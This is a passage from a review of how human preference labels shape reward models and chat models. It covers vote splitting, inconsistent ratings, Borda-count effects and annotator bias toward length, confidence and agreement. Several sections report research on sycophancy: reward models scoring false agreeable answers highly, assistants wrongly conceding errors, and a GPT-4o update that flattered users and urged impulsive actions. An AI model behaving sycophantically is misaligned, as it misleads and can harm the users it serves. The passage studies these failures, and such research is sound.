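Similar responses in a set can also distort the labels. Developers often turn one choice from a set into several pairs, with the chosen response beating each of the others. Suppose half of annotators prefer a warm answer and half a blunt one, but the set contains two nearly identical warm answers and one blunt answer. The annotators who prefer warmth split evenly between the two warm answers, so each gets 25% of the choices and the blunt one gets 50%. In the resulting pairs, the blunt answer beats each warm answer by two to one, although the two styles are equally popular.

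The Bradley-Terry model would fit a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, to that artefact. When extended to larger sets, the model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses are available, and the near-duplicate breaks this assumption.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* looked for signs of vote splitting in PRISM. After adjusting for each model's usual score, it found a correlation of 0.50 between people's ratings of two versions of the same model when both appeared in a set. For different models from the same company, the correlation was 0.33. People who liked one model's answer thus tended to like a related model's answer too, which is the condition for vote splitting. The evidence was too uncertain to confirm that votes did split, and it rested on few pairs of related models.

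### Does a label always record a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt an assumption made in the discussion so far, that annotators have a preference which the task records well or badly. They draw on survey research, including Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. They use the term "constructed preferences" for another finding from psychology, that people build preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

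Constructed preferences still carry some information about a person's values, unlike non-attitudes, which carry none. For example, a person might rate a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity highly when thinking about balance and poorly when thinking about evasiveness. The person cares about both, and the score depends on which comes to mind first.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM and PluriHarms by finding pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They judged similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

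#### What the PRISM figure includes

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and responses. In the rest, people may have been reacting to real differences in the text. The researchers classified by hand the 44 of the 65 pairs in which both responses also came from the same model. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artefacts such as confusion about the task, and one a real but unsettled opinion.

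In the most striking case, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues describe such scores as coming from separate occasions, but some of the 44 cases may be ratings of two identical answers shown on one screen. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model at once, and for a short greeting these could easily be identical. Four of the paper's printed examples include a score of exactly 50, which could also come from a slider that someone barely touched.

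The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up as non-attitudes. The researchers present this as support for their categories, but they had defined non-attitudes largely by the lack of any plausible basis for a preference in the content.

It is also unclear whether 19.9% is the right overall figure. An appendix reports inconsistency in 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and the paper does not explain the difference. The average gap between paired scores, 23.7 points, also fits badly with 19.9%. If four fifths of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by about 60 on average.

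Whatever the true rate, inconsistent ratings of identical text have a limited effect on a reward model, because the model always gives the same prompt and response the same score. They would do more harm when an unstable rating decides which of two different responses is preferred. A 20-point swing can change that preference if the responses are close in quality, but seldom if one is far better.

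#### Seven pairs of prompts about harm

The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher decided that a consistent annotator should give similar scores to the prompts in three pairs, which were meant to be equivalent, and different scores in the other four, where one prompt was meant to be more harmful.

The headline figure of 35.7% is therefore misleading. According to the appendix's classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores differed in the direction the researchers expected. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and for those, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

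Even the supposedly equivalent pairs are open to dispute. One prompt asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its partner asks for detailed steps and omits that reassurance. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated protective purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful. The security pair accounts for a good share of the large differences. 22% of its paired scores were more than 30 points apart, compared with 5% for a harmless pair about executives' education.

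A follow-up survey of only 15 people also found an effect of wording, with a statistically significant shift in one of its two pairs of reworded prompts. Wording probably does affect harm ratings, given how large some of the swings are, but seven pairs and a small survey are too little evidence to show how common the effect is.

#### The 13-point gap and the flipped verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators bias harm ratings downward. They used a different measure of consistency for this claim. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm, then divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random groups of prompts that person had rated. They treated a higher ratio as less consistent. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation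 between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65.

The 13.19 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, filtering out the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the abstract describes a shift of over 13.

The measure may create some of the gap. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so a theme can include both mild and severe requests. An annotator who scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 95 may be distinguishing carefully between them, but the scores vary a lot within the theme. Someone who scores all five near 100 appears consistent. The comparison with random groups adjusts for how widely each person uses the scale, but not for real differences in harm within a theme. Strict annotators may therefore look consistent partly because they make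 fewer distinctions.

The last headline figure is that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Their appendix reports that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and another 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total of 28 prompts (18.7%) may be the source of the headline figure, though they don't say so.

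Some flips are expected anyway, because many PluriHarms prompts are borderline and five people are a small sample. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many flips come from inconsistency itself, but the researchers did not report one.

#### Inattention, noise and what a better model could absorb

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain these annotators' inconsistencies, which persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistency depends on an item's content and wording, which random carelessness would not explain. This shows that the problem goes beyond a few bad annotators, and demographic and psychological traits also did little to predict who was inconsistent. But attention can vary from one item to the next. A person who reads a medical answer closely may skim a greeting, and inconsistency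 would then depend on content even if inattention caused it.

Another objection accepts that labels are noisy and proposes a better model of the noise. A developer could, for instance, give each annotator a a reliability k:

P(annotator a prefers A to B) = σ(k · (r(A) − r(B)))

For someone who clicks at random, k would be close to zero, and their labels would barely affect the reward. More elaborate versions could also let reliability vary by item. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such models exist, but argue that they blur the distinction between non-attitudes, which should be thrown out, and constructed preferences, which may be informative as long as the wording stays fixed. They also argue that ordinary noise models handle errors poorly when those errors are biased towards permissive judgments.

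Their first point is the stronger one. No model can infer from a single label per pair whether an annotator was responding to the substance of a response or to an incidental phrase, so developers would need repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session, and estimate that this would add about 5 to 10% to the cost. The argument about permissive errors depends on the 13-point gap, which has the problems described above. It also concerns ratings of single prompts, whereas general leniency cancels out when one person compares two responses.

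Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting labels this way would improve one.

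## How does a reward model turn uneven labels into a one-sided score?

A reward model gives each response a single score, no matter how much the annotators disagreed. A chat model trained on these scores can drift from what its users want, because the annotators' preferences may differ from the users' and because reinforcement learning may exaggerate whatever majority preference the labels contain.

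### One example, two errors

In an invented example, a user with a steady office job asks whether to leave it and open a bakery. The question has no correct answer. Response A encourages the user to go ahead, and response B suggests testing the idea at weekends first. People in group X prefer A 70% of the time, and people in group Y prefer it 30% of the time. Half the users belong to each group, so users overall are evenly split between A and B.

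The developer happens to recruit a pool in which 80% of annotators belong to X. If everyone labels equally often, the share of labels for A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The reward model receives no information about groups, so this gap applies to every user.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B. By the formula for the best possible chat model, training raises the label odds to the power 1/β:

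odds of A = (0.62/0.38)^(1/β)

The chat model writes A 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

Users were split 50–50, so A is now 49 points too common. Recruitment accounts for 12 of those points and optimisation for the other 37. The same calculation for other pools shows how little imbalance it takes:

| Share of labels from group X | Labels for A | Reward gap | A in output, β = 1 | A in output, β = 0.1 |
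|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 54% | 83% |
| 80% | 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 99% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% |

A representative pool removes both errors here only because the users are exactly split. If 62% of users preferred A, a representative pool would still produce a chat model that writes A 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

In this example, averaged over the two groups, a user has a 50% chance of getting the response they would have preferred, whatever the mix of A and B. With an even mix, each group has that same 50% chance, but when the chat model nearly always writes A, the chance is about 70% for X and 30% for Y.

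Real training, including DPO, only approaches this optimum, so 99% is a limit and not a forecast.

### When do the chat model's shares match people's?

The even start was a convenient assumption, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine what happens without it. In general,

odds of A = (starting odds of A) × (label odds of A)^(1/β)

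Unless errors happen to cancel, the chat model's shares match the annotators' shares only if β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write each response. They match the users' shares only if the annotators also resemble the users.

Xiao and colleagues point out that no language model starts out giving every possible response the same probability. If the starting model is 99 times as likely to write B as A, and 62% of annotators prefer A, training at β = 1 raises A from 1% of the output to only 1.6%. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, some people's preferences all but disappear from the output, even though the reward model has recorded them accurately. Replacing the KL penalty with a related distance measure doesn't help, because the starting model is still the reference point.

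A smaller β weakens the starting model's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference. In the 99-to-1 case, β = 0.1 raises A to 57%, which is closer to the annotators' 62% than the result with β = 1, but only because two large distortions, the starting model's bias against A and the exaggerated majority preference, happen to offset each other.

Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven real starting models are by generating two responses to each prompt with versions of Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect length is the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

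However, that measurement concerns exact wordings. A chat model could encourage the future baker in thousands of ways, each improbable, and their combined probability is what matters to users. A model that strongly favors one particular text over another may therefore still express the second text's point of view.

Xiao and colleagues prove that if developers replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y | x), which favours variety, the best chat model reproduces the reward model's preference shares exactly. But the bonus treats all possible texts evenly, including nonsense, and their first OPT model trained this way wrote text that hardly resembled language. They then limited the bonus to texts that were plausible under the starting model, which cut the mismatch between chat model and reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

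The 41% is less impressive than it looks because Xiao and colleagues divided the rewards by β before measuring the mismatch. The OPT figure comes from β = 0.1, which would turn a 62% majority among annotators into a 99% target. Matching that target brings the chat model closer to the annotators only if the reward model had understated their preferences. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β could correct a badly scaled reward model in this way.

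They also want a model's answers to match the annotators' shares only on questions with no single correct answer. For example, a chat model should not recommend a dangerous dose of antibiotics 38% of the time because 38% of annotators preferred it.

### Why doesn't more data average the bias out?

A larger dataset from the same pool would not solve the recruitment problem. If the pool is 80% X, the share for A would usually fall between 52% and 72% with 100 labels, and between 61% and 63% with 10,000. The extra labels reduce random error, but the estimate settles on 62% instead of the users' 50%.

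Opposite biases among annotators can cancel out, but a lean that most of the pool shares remains, however many labels the same pool supplies.

More data helps if it comes from different people. A developer with 8,000 labels from X and 2,000 from Y could bring the share for A to 50% by adding 6,000 from Y. Adding 6,000 from the original pool instead would barely change that share.

A reward model can also keep leanings from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues call these leanings "surprisingly durable" across different amounts of preference data in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

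### A slight preference counts as much as a strong one

Ordinary labels don't record the strength of a preference, so they can favour the response that does less good. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the encouraging answer A by 1 unit of benefit, and the other 40% prefer the cautious answer B by 5 units, perhaps because they support a family on one salary. If everyone picks the response they prefer, 60% of labels favour A, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. Yet the average benefit of A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 units, so B would do more good.

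*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case with the same structure. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information that could decide whether they can afford college.

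No algorithm can reliably recover how strongly people prefer a response from labels that record only which one they chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Half the labels favour B in both populations, so no method that uses only the labels can determine whether B is better or worse than A on average, even with unlimited data.

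The proof assumes that people always choose what they prefer. If they make more mistakes when two responses seem close, their mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each annotator in the bakery example follows the Bradley-Terry model in the units given. The 60% with a slight preference for A then choose it only 73% of the time, while the others choose B more than 99% of the time, so B now gets 56% of the labels. More careful annotators would make the result worse, because they would stop revealing which preferences were weak.

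Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which the learned ranking does follow average benefit. Roughly, how people value a response must vary independently of their views on other responses, and the variation must follow the same pattern for every response. The Pell Grant case does not meet these conditions, because information about the grant divides people far more than most other content does.

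Counting how strongly people hold their preferences could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. It also assumes that one person's unit of benefit equals another's, which nobody can determine from a label.

### With three responses, the majority favourite can lose

When labellers compare only two responses, the one that most labels favour gets the higher reward. With three or more, the reward model is fitted to several comparisons at once, and the majority's favourite can score lower than another response.

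Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. In the bakery example, an annotator's group is hidden context, and so are their instructions and mood. They prove that when hidden context affects the labels, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower.

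The proof's main assumptions are that labels are unlimited, every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can give any response any score. When the loss is at its lowest, the total wins that the rewards predict for a response against its rivals equal its actual total. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. A small penalty on large rewards makes the two totals differ slightly but doesn't change the ranking.

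Suppose a third response to the future baker, C, says to keep the job and forget the idea. Annotators rank the three responses as follows:

- 60% prefer A, then B, then C.
- 30% prefer B, then C, then A.
- 10% prefer C, then B, then A.

Response A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 90% against C, an average of 65%. C averages 25%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results puts B's reward about 0.15 above A's, even though most annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A's reward would be 0.41 above B's, so including an unpopular third response reverses the order of the other two.

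Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same percentages in a case where A also has the highest average benefit. The learned reward can therefore conflict with both the majority preference and average benefit.

This outcome isn't clearly a mistake. B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last, so a developer who wants to avoid advice that many people dislike might well choose B. C's role is harder to defend, because the responses in a dataset depend on what a model happened to write.

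Real datasets also don't meet the assumptions. Many contain only two responses per prompt, and for those the Borda count is the majority vote. The theorem matters when a reward model learns about kinds of response, such as encouraging or cautious ones, across thousands of prompts. Even then, the pairs are unlikely to be evenly distributed. If most of them compare encouraging responses with cautious ones, the encouraging responses would again score higher in this example.

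The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who ranks A first pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35% and A would get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but they don't show that annotators act on it. To do so, a crowdworker would need to know roughly what everyone else preferred and care about the result.

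#### A test with two sets of instructions

In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. The researchers then studied hidden context in language data, using Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The hidden context here is the instruction that each annotator followed, which affects the label but isn't given to a reward model trained on the combined data.

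Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B into three reward models. They tested each on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chat model's safety training. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

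The harmlessness model picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The combined model did so 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. Mixing the labels thus kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection against jailbreaks.

The combined model's rate of 25.1% is close to 28%, the average of the other two rates. This is consistent with a single score blending the two instructions, but it isn't a specific test of the Borda count, because many other ways of blending them would give a similar rate.

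In the original data, prompts in the harmlessness part mostly tried to provoke harmful answers, so a reward model could infer which standard applied. To hide this context, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half the dataset by the opposite standard. The effect might be smaller with the original human labels. They also trained reward models that output a range of possible scores to represent such disagreement.

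### What a trained reward model picks up from its labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how the same Anthropic dataset affects a reward model's scores by comparing two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on data on summaries, web-based answers and instruction following, and the other on that data plus Anthropic's comparisons.

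GPT-4 Turbo marked each of the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were possible distractions, which Revel and colleagues call spoiler features. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward with the others held constant, and they call this estimate the feature imprint.

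The labels moved the reward strongly towards harmlessness, their intended target, but did not remove the preference for eloquence. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first reward model and 2.09 in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless response would beat an otherwise equal harmful one 30% of the time in the first model and 89% in the second. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so an eloquent response would still beat an otherwise equal plain one about 69% of the time.

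The second model scored the annotators' preferred response higher in 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the first. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% alignment resistance. In 8% of all pairs, the first model's scores matched the label but the second model's did not.

Some resistance is unavoidable when people disagree but each response gets a single score. In the bakery example, even a perfect reward model would contradict the 38% of labels that favour B. The responses in Anthropic's pairs were also often very similar, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs.

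When GPT-4 Turbo preferred one response, it tended to agree with the reward models. It chose the annotators' preferred response in 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but in only 34% of the pairs where both preferred the other response. Revel and colleagues suggest that the language models share a notion of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. However, labelling errors would produce the same pattern, and the researchers could not inspect the pretraining data for a common source. GPT-4 Turbo also produced their feature labels, some of which changed when a different model did the labelling.

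Finally, they had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the dataset in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive.

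## Do annotators reward length, confidence and agreement, and does this make chat models less helpful?

People comparing two chat responses can easily see which is longer, neater or more confident, but checking whether either is true takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) suspected that annotators therefore rely on surface qualities. If they do, the reward model could learn this preference and pass it on to the chat model. But a longer or warmer answer is sometimes better, so preferring such answers doesn't prove that annotators made a mistake.

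### What a length-controlled comparison can settle

Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. This could reflect good judgment. Explaining what to do about the two missed days, for example, would make the blunt antibiotics answer, B, more useful. But adding a sentence that only restates the user's question would make it slightly worse. An annotator who prefers the longer version in both cases produces the same kind of label each time, even though only the first addition improves the answer.

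A length-controlled comparison is meant to remove the effect of length, by comparing answers of similar length or by adjusting the results statistically. Suppose chat model X beats chat model Y in 60% of comparisons and usually writes more. If X wins only half the time when the answers are equally long, its advantage came from length or from something that accompanies length, such as examples and explanations. The comparison can't separate these two causes, because controlling for length removes useful detail along with padding. If X still wins 60% of the time, length does not explain its advantage.

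To test whether length alone raises the ratings that people or reward models give, researchers need pairs of answers that contain the same information but differ in length.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to build pairs of answers that differed in only one of five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any habits of the rewriting model would appear in both.

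They used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They also tested three commercial language models as judges.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for lists. The reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often, so people seem to share the preference for lists, at least for these questions. The reward models chose the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs.

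A reward model can often disagree with people about a feature without favouring it. People chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often, yet they disagreed on about 40% of those pairs. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about half. For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models chose the altered answer much more often than people did.

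The commercial language models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. Developers who replace human annotators with language models could therefore make this problem worse.

The pairs did not isolate each feature perfectly. In the paper's example of lengthening, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification", so the longer answer also has more jargon. Participants could also call a pair a tie. The paper's measure of disagreement counts a tie as a preference for the plain answer, so some disagreements may be cases in which people had no preference.

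#### How much of the skew is in the training labels

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response used a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then measured how well each feature predicted the preferred answer in the rewritten pairs. On average, people slightly disliked these features (correlation of −0.12), while reward models tended to score answers with them higher (+0.36).

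Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn weak patterns in labels into strong preferences. This is plausible for jargon, where the labels were only slightly skewed. However, a preference inherited from the pretrained model could produce the same result, and they did not train a comparison model on labels without the skew.

#### Adding examples in which the feature loses

To correct the reward models, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the feature, and kept the other response as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models on these pairs mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers.

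The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. People judged only 100 pairs per feature, so each increase amounts to about four or five pairs, but overcorrection is a sensible explanation. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so training them to dislike both features moved them further from people's choices.

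Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chat model with the corrected rewards, so their evidence on length and formatting does not show that users would receive better answers.

### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a mistake in the labels, because they asked crowdworkers about facts. One group rated the overall quality of answers, while another checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and unreasonable refusals. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most and factual errors much less, so a reward model trained on such ratings would penalize factual errors only weakly.

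In a second experiment, the researchers gave chat models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. They also checked a sample of answers for errors themselves. After they excluded refusals, the two groups reported these rates of factual error:

| Style of answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
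| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found the most errors there. The crowdworkers had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they had a way to catch these errors.

The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error across five styles, or about 60 per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers, too few to show that assertive answers are less accurate. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger, although the researchers knew what they were testing and don't claim that their ratings were unbiased.

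Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Annotators may reward confidence, or good answers may sound confident. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which may partly explain why cautious answers had the lowest ratings.

The evidence from chat models is much weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. Meta trained Llama 2 13B Chat with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. The models also differed in size, base model and data, so Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary. They did not measure how assertiveness affects a reward model's scores.

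More preference training does not always make a model more confident. InstructGPT's annotators were told to reward epistemic humility, and the model hedged too much. How much annotators reward confidence may depend heavily on the instructions developers give them.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need a correction. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and a regression estimated how each feature affected the annotators' choices with the others held constant.

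Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

Agreeing with the user is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* used a language model to grade both how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built from deliberately varied responses.

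Some of this preference may be harmless. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, but people may have preferred those answers because they were correct. Invalid claims about morality or relationships are a better test of sycophancy, and for these the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Human feedback can therefore reward unwarranted agreement, but the datasets differ too much to show that annotators generally prefer it.

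#### What the reward model scores

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from AI labels. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared the scores of persuasive, sycophantic answers that agreed with the user with those of answers that corrected the user. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

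The researchers made this test deliberately hard by generating 4,096 versions of each sycophantic answer and keeping the one that a related reward model scored highest. The bare corrections also contained no explanation, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for detail. The results show that this reward model could favour a false answer, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Crowdworkers had similar trouble. They usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging misconceptions they did not hold themselves, and they had no internet access. More labels from people in the same position would not necessarily fix the reward model.

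#### What happened to the chat model

All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested showed sycophancy. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (in Llama 2). When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. This behaviour clearly made the assistants less helpful, but the models date from 2023, and the behaviour alone does not show that preference labels caused the sycophancy.

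To look for a cause, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Selecting with Claude 2's reward model made a version of Claude 1.3 less likely to give a wrong answer that matched the user's view or to repeat a user's mistake. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to flatter users about work they liked.

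Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or instruction tuning had probably contributed to it. The reward model did not remove this sycophancy, and the reward model's effect depended on the type of sycophancy and on how the researchers optimised the answers.

#### When does RLHF amplify sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that can explain such mixed results. Take a prompt containing a false claim, and divide the starting model's possible responses into those that agree with the claim and those that correct it. At the best possible solution to the RLHF objective, agreement becomes more common exactly when

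average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses > average of exp(r/β) over correcting responses

Here r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Each average gives more weight to responses the starting model is more likely to write. When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition holds if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. When β is small, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have the higher average reward.

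As with other biases in the reward, the effect is small if the starting model almost never writes the favoured kind of response.

To connect the condition to labels, Shapira and colleagues take pairs of agreeing and correcting responses and average the log odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' preferences, a positive average means that agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones.

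Training can reduce sycophancy even when annotators prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose an agreeing answer is compared with ten equally likely corrections. It beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but loses to the tenth 99% of the time. The average log odds that the agreeing answer wins are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. A small amount of training would therefore reduce sycophancy, even though annotators choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall.

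The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A chat model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned version.

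This supports the link from rewards to behaviour but does not trace the rewards to particular human labels. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception may prefer to see it confirmed. Chatbot Arena works this way, which fits its large gap on invalid moral claims, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

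#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which record users' reactions, not comparisons by paid crowdworkers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish an experiment that removed only the user feedback.

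The case is therefore not direct evidence that crowdworkers reward flattery. If OpenAI's account is right, its main reward signal had been discouraging flattery, but the company did not say how much of that signal came from human labels.

OpenAI's tests also show how easily a developer can mistake approval for helpfulness. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to a response that encourages an impulsive decision, then regret the decision later.

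### Familiar phrasing

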